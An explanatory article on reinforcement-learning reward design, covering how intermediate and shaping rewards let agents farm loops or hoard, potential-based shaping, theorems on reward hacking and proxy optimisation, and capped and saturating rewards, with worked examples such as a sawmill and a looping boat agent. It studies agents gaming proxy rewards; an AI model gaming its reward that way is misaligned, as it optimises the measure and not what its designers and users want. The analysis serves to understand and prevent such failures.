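# Why rewarding intermediate quantities produces degenerate strategies, and what capped and saturating rewards do about it

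## What an intermediate reward is and how an agent comes to prefer it to the task

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to make larger total rewards more likely. Developers have used these methods to train strong players of complex video games and now use them on language models. The methods work as intended only if the reward describes what the designer wants. Very often, the designer instead rewards an intermediate quantity, something measurable that usually precedes success but is not itself success, such as wood gathered, checkpoints touched, enemy pieces captured, or reasoning steps written. Agents trained this way tend to accumulate the quantity and neglect the goal. One well-known boat-racing agent went in circles collecting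 points and never finished the course.

### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. In a strategy game, the state is the position of every unit and the contents of every store. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a match or a level. The reward is a single number the agent receives at each step, which can be zero or negative.

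What the agent learns to maximise is a sum of these numbers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the return from step *t* as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84, so quick success scores higher than slow success. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic. He also gives a handy conversion: a discount factor of 1 − 1/*T* corresponds to an agent that expects to go on for roughly *T* steps. That makes 0.99 a horizon of about a hundred steps and 0.9 a horizon of about ten.

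Saying that an agent "prefers" chopping wood means only that chopping led to higher returns in training than the other things the agent tried, so the training procedure made chopping more probable. The agent need not have misunderstood the task, because the task affects training only through the reward.

### Why designers pay before the end

The simplest reward is given only for success, but an untrained agent acts more or less at random and almost never succeeds. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of an agent told to make a cup of coffee. The agent gets no reward until it has turned on the coffee maker, which may itself be hard to learn. Until then every attempt scores zero, even one that is nearly right, so the agent can't learn which attempts were better.

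In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) describe the same problem in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players harvest resources, build barracks and produce combat units. An untrained agent rarely even attacks, because it has six types of action and four directions, and must pick the right kind of move in the right direction many times before one of its units reaches the enemy. If it does get a reward, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it. In early experiments, the agent sometimes learned nothing useful, and they hypothesized that too many updates on zero-reward games had made the policy settle prematurely, with little randomness left for further exploration.

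A shaping reward is extra reward added to the task's own reward to speed up learning. If the agent is rewarded for picking up the cup, it has something to learn from early in training. But the agent now maximises the sum of both rewards, and the best policy for that sum may differ from the best policy for the task. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to touch and release the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

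In Huang and Ontañón's hardest task, beating a mostly random opponent, the shaped reward gave 5 for winning and 7 for each combat unit, so a single unit was worth more than victory. It also gave smaller amounts for harvesting, buildings, workers and attacks. In the typical game they show, an agent trained on this reward builds workers and barracks, produces fighters and attacks the enemy, but has still not won at step 6,000. A second agent, which learned only from the result of the match, was about to win at step 440. These two games are illustrations, not averages, and early in training the second agent mostly carried out actions chosen by an auxiliary agent that was itself learning from the shaped reward. The intermediate rewards were useful for finding victories but were a poor thing to maximise.

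### What exactly the reward pays for

A designer who wants a simulated settlement to thrive might reward wood. "Rewarding wood" can mean four different things, which create different incentives.

The reward can depend on how much the agent has stored, such as one point per step for each log. Ten logs left in the store for fifty steps then earn 500 points, while ten logs used for a roof earn no further points. An agent rewarded this way has reason to collect logs early and never build.

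Rewarding gains in the stock stops the agent from earning reward by hoarding, because a log counts only in the step when it is added to the store. If losses count as negative reward, taking ten logs out and putting them back earns about zero in total. Potential-based shaping makes this cancellation exact by rewarding the discounted change in a score assigned to states. If the designer rewards gains and ignores losses, the agent can earn reward forever by dropping and picking up the same log. Huang and Ontañón rewarded gains in one of their easier tasks, where the agent's reward depended on how much closer its nearest unit had come to the enemy base since the previous step.

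An event is something that happens at a moment, such as a tree falling, a mill opening or a unit reaching a checkpoint. Mirchandani and colleagues give their agent a bonus when it completes a simple instruction, such as going to the red ball, on the way to a longer one. An agent can farm a repeatable event, that is, repeat it for its own sake, so they reward each instruction only once per episode. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a µRTS player trained to follow commands, each with its own measurable test of success. By the end of training, the player passed the tests for "offense" and "harass" in 79% of the scored attempts. But compared with games without the command, "offense" made no detectable difference to how far forward the army stood, and "harass"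 made none to the share of workers in the enemy's half. The command to build heavy units had a slightly lower pass rate, yet it raised their share of the new army from zero to 100%. A high rate of rewarded events was therefore poor evidence of the behaviour the designers wanted, perhaps because the player was already doing enough to pass the "offense" and "harass" tests without the commands.

The intermediate reward furthest from the goal is one given for taking an action. *Gym-µRTS* (2021), which describes a training environment for the same game, gives the agent 1 point for each valid attack action it issues. An attack takes five frames to complete, and the agent receives the point on the first, before the attack lands.

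### A sawmill, worked through

A small example shows how much these choices matter. An agent in the settlement can gather 1 wood per step by hand, or it can spend 30 steps building a sawmill. It earns nothing while building, but the finished mill yields 5 wood per step with no further work. In this example, the run has no fixed end and each log counted is worth 1 point.

Gathering by hand yields 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). The mill yields five times as much per step but starts 30 steps later, so its value is 5γ³⁰/(1 − γ). If only wood the agent gathers itself counts, the mill's output is worth nothing, and an agent that builds the mill can do no better than return to gathering afterward, which is worth γ³⁰/(1 − γ).

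| What counts | Discount factor | Gather by hand | Build the sawmill first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wood | 0.99 | 100 | about 370 |
| All wood | 0.9 | 10 | about 2 |
| Only wood gathered by the agent's own actions | 0.99 | 100 | about 74 |
| Only wood gathered by the agent's own actions | 0.9 | 10 | about 0.4 |

When the reward counts all wood, building the mill is the better choice if 5γ³⁰ exceeds 1, which requires a discount factor above roughly 0.948. When it counts only the wood the agent gathers itself, building the mill is worse at every discount factor below 1, because it only delays the reward. Under either rule, after 200 steps the settlement has received 200 logs if the agent gathers by hand and 850 if it builds the mill.

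An agent that keeps gathering in this example is in a hand-labour loop. It repeats manual actions that earn reward or meet a quota now instead of building something that would do the work for it. "Hand-labour loop" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The example contains three causes of such a loop, and each needs a different fix.

**The reward makes the loop optimal.** This happens when only the agent's own gathering counts. The learner is working correctly, so more training or better exploration will only make it gather wood more efficiently. The designer has to change what earns reward. Rewards for actions are especially prone to this problem, because a machine's output involves no action by the agent and so earns nothing. The problem also arises when intermediate rewards can add up to more than the reward for the task. In *Gym-µRTS*, a win is worth 10 points and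 a combat unit 4, so three units earn more than a win. The paper acknowledges that an agent can earn more through other good behaviour than by winning outright. The designers avoided a much larger reward for winning because, in their anecdotal experience, very large rewards can make learning worse. Designers still combine intermediate rewards with a reward for winning. The player that Leenders and colleagues trained in 2026 is rewarded for the outcome of the match and also for collecting resources, constructing, attacking and producing military units.

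**The discount factor is too low.** Here all wood earns reward, and the mill would be the better choice if the agent gave enough weight to later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's horizon is about ten steps and the mill takes thirty, so the mill's income is discounted to almost nothing. Raising the discount factor fixes this without changing the reward. A short episode has the same effect as a low discount factor. Even with no discounting, the mill overtakes hand gathering only if the episode lasts at least 38 steps, so an agent whose episodes always end at step 35 earns more reward by never building the mill.

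**The learner settles on the loop although something better exists.** Now all wood counts and γ is 0.99, so the mill is worth more than three times as much as gathering, but the agent may still never find it. Many training procedures are policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps towards higher return. Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy they provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Always gathering can be a local optimum. Suppose that on each step the agent builds with some fixed probability and otherwise gathers, and that a half-built mill keeps its progress. An agent that builds half the time has an expected return of about 297 and will probably learn to build more. But an agent that has learned to gather and builds on only one step in fifty needs 1,500 steps on average to finish the mill. Its expected return is about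 98, less than the 100 it would get by never building. Building on one step in forty would lower the return to about 97.5, so small steps towards higher return lead this agent back to gathering all the time.

Random exploration is a slow remedy. A common scheme has the agent take its best-known action most of the time and a random one with probability 0.1. With two actions to choose from, an agent that favours gathering then builds on one step in twenty, so the thirty building steps a mill needs take 600 steps on average. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent would almost never see a mill finished. If an interrupted mill had to be restarted from scratch, even the agent that builds half the time would complete thirty building steps in a row only about once in a billion attempts. Murphy describes a simple variant in which the agent repeats its randomly chosen action for several steps, which is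 a much better way to discover long tasks. An intermediate reward for mill parts would also help, but it would add another quantity that the agent could accumulate for its own sake.

Watching the agent chop wood doesn't reveal which cause is at work, because the behaviour looks the same in each case. The designer can find out by writing a simple script that builds the mill, running it in the training environment and computing its return with the reward and discount factor used in training. If the script scores higher than the agent, the agent has failed to learn something that the reward already favours. If it scores lower, the designer can repeat the calculation with a higher discount factor and a longer episode. If the script still scores lower, the reward itself favours chopping wood. To write the script, the designer must already know what the better behaviour looks like, which is easy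 with a sawmill but much harder in a game or workplace where nobody has yet worked out the best strategy.

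## Theory of which intermediate rewards can be farmed

A designer can often work out before training whether an intermediate reward can be farmed. Farming requires a loop, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started, with some reward collected on the way. The danger depends on how much reward the loop gives compared with finishing the task.

### When a loop beats finishing

Suppose an agent can go round a loop of *k* steps and receive a bonus *b* on the last step of each lap. It can instead finish the task in *n* steps, which pays a prize *P* on the last step and ends the episode. If there is no time limit, going round forever is worth

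$$b\gamma^{k-1} + b\gamma^{2k-1} + b\gamma^{3k-1} + \dots = \frac{b\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

Finishing is worth $P\gamma^{n-1}$, so it is the better choice only if

$$P > \frac{b\,\gamma^{k-n}}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

If an agent gets a bonus of 1 on the last step of every 4-step lap and the discount factor is 0.99, looping forever is worth about 24.6. If the task takes 20 steps to finish, the prize for finishing has to exceed about 29.8 before finishing is better. With a prize of 25, the agent gets the highest return by never finishing.

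Making a few laps and then finishing is never better than both finishing immediately and circling forever. After each lap the agent is back where it began, facing the same choice, so if one lap is worth making, the next one is too. This changes when there is a time limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps with no discounting, any prize above 5 makes it best to complete 245 laps and finish in the last 20 steps. A larger prize then ensures that the agent finishes eventually, but doesn't stop the farming.

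In the sawmill example, raising the discount factor made the agent willing to build. Here it makes looping more attractive, because the agent gives more weight to the rewards from later laps. The break-even prize is about 15.7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 254 at 0.999. A designer who raises the discount factor to encourage long projects therefore has to recheck every loop in the environment. Shorter loops are also more dangerous, because the agent collects the bonus more often. If it can collect the bonus on every step, the break-even prize at a discount factor of 0.99 is 121.

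### Gains, losses and stocks

The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with two common ways of rewarding an agent for a resource. Suppose an agent starts with a log in its hands, and on each step it can keep holding the log, drop it or pick it up. The table gives the return from following each of three policies forever under four reward rules, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Payment rule | Hold the log | Drop it and pick it up, over and over | Drop it and leave it |
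|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each pick-up | 0 | 49.75 | 0 |
| 1 point for each step that ends with the log in hand | 100 | 49.75 | 0 |
| 1 point for each pick-up, minus 1 for each drop | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Potential-based shaping, with a log in hand scored at 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the first rule, a task that takes 20 steps would need a prize above 60 to compete with dropping the log and picking it up again. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers met this problem early. When they gave a positive reward in one area and no penalty for leaving it, the agent gained reward by visiting the area many times.

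Rewarding the agent at every step for the stock it holds encourages hoarding instead. Holding the log is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points, in future reward. An agent that could use the log to build a roof would do so only if the roof immediately gave more than 100 points. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small model in which an agent passes through an instrumental goal, useful only as a means, on the way to a terminal goal with reward *M*. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is as little as *M*/20 per step, and *M* is large and the waits long enough, the policy with the highest average proxy reward is to stay there forever.

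Penalising drops as well as rewarding pick-ups removes the gain from juggling the log. But holding the log still scores one point more than dropping it, although neither has helped with any task. Only the last rule in the table scores all three behaviours equally.

### Potential-based shaping

That rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to rewards that lacked this form. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be high for states that look promising. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the task's own reward plus

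$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof that this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged takes only a few lines. Over the first *N* steps of a run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when the agent takes its next step. If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the run never ends, $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as *N* grows, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state, which no action can change.

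The return of every run from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same constant, and so does the expected return of every policy. This preserves the order of all the policies, not only which one is best. A policy that was nearly optimal for the task still falls short of the best by the same margin. In the log example, Φ is 1 with the log in hand and 0 without it, so every entry in the last row is −1.

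No policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping, but individual steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward. Picking up the log gives a reward of 0.99, and dropping it gives −1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The Delta rule for scoring a language model's reasoning steps relies on a similar cancellation between neighbouring steps.

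Klassen (2016) works through an example without discounting in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. A bicycle moves along a row of four states towards a goal worth 100 points, and each step has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, and the bicycle can keep repeating it, much as one published bicycle-riding agent learned to ride in circles. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as before the designer added anything, and the agent still gets extra reward for moving forward.

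*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves a converse, which people often state too strongly. For any shaping reward on transitions that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task in which it leads to the wrong policy. A designer who knows neither how the environment works nor what the task rewards therefore has no guarantee that such a shaping reward is safe. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe, but the paper's abstract says any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to designers who have certain kinds of partial knowledge about the environment's dynamics.

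The converse still allows a shaping reward that isn't potential-based to be harmless in some environments. One example is a bonus for opening a door that stands on the only path to the goal and never shuts again. Every policy that reaches the goal collects the bonus exactly once, so the quickest route remains best. With discounting, though, the bonus is not potential-based. Waiting earns no bonus before or after the door opens, so the potential would have to be zero in both cases, and opening the door would then earn no bonus either. The bonus is safe because of how this environment works, so a designer who later lets the door close has to check again.

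### Where the guarantee stops

In an episode that ends after *N* steps, the term $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, which end the episode. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, as practically every discount factor in use does.

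Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. He had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero, but that fails because a designer could place the same misleading potentials one step before the end. Suppose the potential is the number of logs in store, the store starts empty, the episode stops after 200 steps and there is no discounting. An agent that gathers one log per step gains 200 points from shaping, so it is again rewarded for its final stock. If the terminal potential is zero, the last shaping reward cancels the points gained before it, and the total from shaping is zero.

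**Discounts.** The γ in the shaping reward has to be the one the agent uses in training. The third rule in the table, which pays 1 for a pick-up and charges 1 for a drop, is a plain difference in potential, with a discount factor of 1 inside the shaping reward and 0.99 outside it. Working through the sum again gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

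The extra term is a stock reward that in effect gives the agent 1 − γ times its current potential on every step. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 100 earns 1 point per step for staying put. The mismatch is harmless when the potentials are small relative to the task's reward, but large potentials bring back hoarding.

**Learning.** Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy but doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the highest return the agent could get from each state. Klassen explains that shaping with it makes the optimal value of every state zero. The best action in any state then scores zero and every worse action scores less, so the agent has to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025)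 points out.

In practice designers approximate the potential. Klassen describes grid-world experiments from the 1999 paper in which the agent's moves succeeded 80% of the time and the potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and each flag raised the potential by a fixed amount, which rewarded the agent for reaching checkpoints without letting it farm them.

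A poor approximation can slow learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that estimate the return from each action in each state. He proved that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on their updates as starting them with estimates based on the potential. A misleading potential therefore acts like bad initial estimates, which the agent has to correct through experience.

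If shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, as in the proof, it doesn't change the gradient that policy-gradient methods follow. A sawmill agent that has settled on gathering by hand therefore remains at a local optimum after the designer adds a potential for half-built mills. Shaping can still help the agent by making its gradient estimates less noisy, since useful feedback arrives sooner.

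Researchers have also tried to convert arbitrary shaping rewards into potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a conversion in 2015, but that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

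### When a proxy can be hacked

Potential-based shaping adds to the task's own reward, but often the designer has no usable measure of the task and trains the agent on a proxy alone. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this can go wrong. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The two ways of counting wood in the sawmill example are such a pair at a discount factor of 0.99, since they rank gathering and building in opposite orders.

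Their illustration is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms gives a reversal, because skipping the kitchen loses at most 1 in true value and any gain in the proxy adds at least 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, there is a reversal, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which has twice the true value.

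Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. If the attic and bedroom are really worth 1 and 1.5 and the kitchen is worth 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is unsafe, because it gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, than for the kitchen alone. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything the designer leaves out matters less in total than any single thing the designer includes.

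These safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not cleaning it, and they disappear if it can act at random. In the earlier house, every room is worth 1 and the designer rewards only the attic and bedroom. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores lower on the proxy, at 0.5, but higher on the true reward, at 1.5.

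Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result holds because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this geometrically. Two rewards are hackable if some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies can change by small amounts in every direction. The rewards remain hackable even if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

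Potential-based shaping fits this result. Adding it to the task's reward preserves the ranking of policies from a given start, so it can't be hacked. Used alone, it can't be hacked either, but it gives every policy the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Any reward that ranks policies differently from the task, and doesn't treat them all alike, is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (the discounted numbers of times they take each action in each state) do not all lie on one straight line. But most current agents are neural networks that give every action some probability, and training can adjust those probabilities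 continuously, so the theorem about all policies is the relevant one.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny reversal between two obscure policies as seriously as a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving test. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy cleans each room half the time, for a true value of 1.5. A robot trained on the attic alone that learns to clean nothing else scores 1, so it counts as hacking. A robot trained on the attic and bedroom scores at least 2, so it does not. This test is probably more useful to a designer deciding whether a proxy is good enough to use, although the result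 depends on the choice of base policy.

### Shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a case in which optimizing a hackable proxy does unlimited damage. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all increase forever. The designer's proxy rewards only some of them, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

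If this process converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly to free resources, use them to increase a rewarded attribute, and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the designer rewards only revenue and engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, values chosen here for easy arithmetic.

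| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked early would find the proxy working well, because revenue and engagement were neglected at the start. In a settlement, the shared resource could be working hours, and the proxy could reward wood but not food.

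In this example the loss stops because diversity and well-being can fall only to zero. The main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This typically results from diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue adds less value or uses more of the shared resource. Second, the minimum of some unrewarded attribute must be low enough. The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that always increases with the rewarded attributes, which includes a concave curve that flattens but never becomes level, but not a reward with a hard cap.

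Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent this. If the agent must leave the unrewarded attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, this also rules out any improvement, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining resources allow. The designer can instead keep changing the proxy, always rewarding the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of shared resource. At the start these are revenue and engagement, which give 0.5 each, compared with about 0.07 each for the other two. When all four attributes reach 5, they give equal utility per unit and the designer should stop. This method is guaranteed to work only if the agent never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to react, and the designer knows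 the true trade-offs well enough to choose the next proxy.

### What the theorems leave open about a trained agent

Neither theorem implies that a particular agent will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," since a reversal may involve behaviour that training never reaches. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an agent that pushes the proxy as high as it can go. A real training run may stop while true utility is still rising, and their theorem can't be used to work out how many steps remain before utility starts to fall.

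Both results also leave out exploration, which can matter more than the ranking of policies. In the 4-step loop example, suppose the prize for finishing is 100, far above the break-even value of 29.8, and the agent has two actions at each step. Suppose also that the loop and the finish each require one exact sequence of actions. An agent acting at random completes a given lap with probability 1 in 16 and the 20-step route to the finish with probability about 1 in a million. It will probably learn to go round the loop long before it sees the prize, although finishing has the higher return. If the loop needed 20 steps and the task only four, the agent might never discover farming, even if it were the best policy.

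## Theory of caps, saturating curves and gates

Farming is most dangerous when an agent can keep collecting reward from a loop indefinitely, so an obvious remedy is to limit the reward from an intermediate quantity. Designers can do this in several ways, some of which leave farming as rewarding as before. In the table, *r* is the reward on one step, *x* is the amount of the intermediate quantity, and the designer chooses *c*, *b*, *m*, *w* and *k*.

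| Design | Reward | Most that one episode can pay | Effect on farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step clip | min(*r*, *c*) on each step | *cT* over *T* steps | Shrinks large single rewards but stops no loop |
| Count cap | *b* for each of the first *m* events | *bm* | Ends the pay after *m* events |
| Saturating curve | Each rise in *w*(1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)), with *x* a lifetime count | *w* | Makes each further lap worth less |
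| The same curve as a potential | γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), with Φ = *w*(1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)) and *x* the stock | Zero, if the store starts empty and the final potential is zero | Removes the gain from every loop |
| Gate on success | Any of the above, but only if the episode succeeds | Nothing without success, otherwise the limit of the reward behind the gate | Stops loops that replace finishing, but not padding before the finish |

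### Limits on a step and limits on an episode

A per-step clip keeps one rare, very large reward from dominating training, but the total still grows over the episode. In the 4-step loop that gives 1 point per lap, a clip at 1 has no effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step.

Clipping the whole reward can make farming more attractive, because it also cuts the prize for finishing. In the loop example, a prize of 100 was more than enough to make finishing the better choice. Clipped to 1, the prize is worth 0.83 to an agent 20 steps from the finish, while circling forever is still worth 24.6.

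A clip can also remove the reason to build machines. If wood in the sawmill example counts only up to 1 per step, the finished mill earns no more than gathering by hand, and the 30 steps spent building it earn nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the clip lowers the value of building the mill from about 370 to about 74, compared with 100 for gathering by hand, so a reward that previously favoured building now produces a hand-labour loop.

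A limit on each step does limit the episode if no step can earn more than zero. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, proposed such a rule for process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from the score and cuts off anything positive:

$$r_{\text{clip}} = \min(r - \eta,\ 0)$$

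These rewards are never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total. But the rule favours short solutions. With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.85 gets a reward of −0.05, so ten such steps total −0.5 and two total −0.1.

A count cap limits how many times the agent can earn a reward in an episode. In the loop example, without a cap, a prize of 25 for finishing is too small to stop the agent circling forever. If only the first five laps earn reward, the best policy is to make five laps and then finish, which is worth 21.4, compared with 20.7 for finishing immediately and 4.5 for circling forever. The agent now finishes 20 steps late instead of never finishing. The cap does not change the break-even value of 29.8, and the agent still makes every rewarded lap whenever the prize is below that.

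The agent also has to know how many more events will be rewarded. If its observations don't include this count, the same action in what looks like the same state earns a reward early in the episode but not later, so the agent can't reliably learn when to stop.

### A curve that flattens

A count cap pays the full rate and then nothing. A saturating curve lowers the rate gradually. One common choice is

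$$f(x) = w\,(1 - e^{-x/k}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{w}{k}\,e^{-x/k}$$

where *w* is the most the term can pay and *k* sets how quickly it flattens. With *w* = 10 and *k* = 20, the marginal value of another log is 0.5e^(−*x*/20).

| Logs gathered | Total reward | Value of one more log, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 0.02 |
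| 100 | 9.9 | 0.003 |

If the agent could earn 0.1 by doing something else in the time it takes to gather a log, it should gather until 0.5e^(−*x*/20) falls to 0.1, at 20 ln 5, or about 32 logs. Under a flat rate of 0.5 per log it would never stop, because gathering would always earn more than the alternative.

With the saturating curve, the agent stops collecting logs only when something else is a better use of its time. If the alternative is worth 0.01, it collects about 78 logs, and if the alternative is worth nothing, it never stops. A hard cap that gives 0.5 points for each of the first 20 logs has the same starting rate and the same maximum of 10 points, but it ends the incentive at 20 logs whatever the alternatives are worth. The hard cap is better if the designer knows how much wood the settlement needs, while the curve is better if the designer doesn't know but has set sensible rewards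 for the alternatives.

Saturating curves also encourage variety. If stone has the same curve as wood and takes as long to gather, the first stone earns more than a second log, so the agent ends up with about equal amounts of each. With a fixed reward per item, it would have no reason to switch.

The maximum of *w* holds only if *x* can't fall without penalty and then rise again. Suppose *x* is the current stock, and the designer rewards each rise in *f* and ignores each fall. The first log in an empty store earns 0.49. An agent that throws the log away and picks it up again earns another 0.49, and over 200 steps it can do this 100 times for about 49 points, nearly five times the supposed maximum. Because the first log earns the most, the agent has a reason to keep the store almost empty. It could also gather 32 logs for 8 points, use them up and gather 32 more for another 8, whether it built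 a roof with the first batch or burned it.

The designer can fix this by making *x* a lifetime count, which never falls, so the total reward stays below 10 points. But if the count includes every pick-up, the agent can still earn nearly all of those points by repeatedly dropping and picking up a single log. The count should therefore track something the agent can't easily repeat, such as felling a new tree. A lifetime count also gives almost no reward for replacing wood that the settlement has lost in a fire.

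The other fix is to penalize losses by setting the reward to *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) whether the stock rises or falls. Ignoring discounting, the episode's total is then the final value of *f* minus its starting value, again below 10. But an agent that uses its 32 logs for a roof loses 8 points, so building is worthwhile only if the reward for the roof is more than 8. The agent still has an incentive to hoard, though it can't exceed 10 points. Giving a reward of *f*(*x*) on every step instead would restore that incentive in full, since a well-stocked agent could then collect nearly 2,000 points in 200 steps.

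**The curve as a potential.** If the designer uses the same curve as a potential, the shaping rewards telescope and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The agent then has no special reason to stop at 32 logs, because only the task's own reward determines when it should stop. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent holding 32 logs receives a shaping reward of about −0.08 per step, and over time these negative rewards cancel the 8 points it received for gathering the logs. A potential is therefore the better choice when the designer has a sound reward for the task and only wants feedback to arrive sooner. It can't add a preference for a reasonable stock of wood if the task's reward doesn't already include one.

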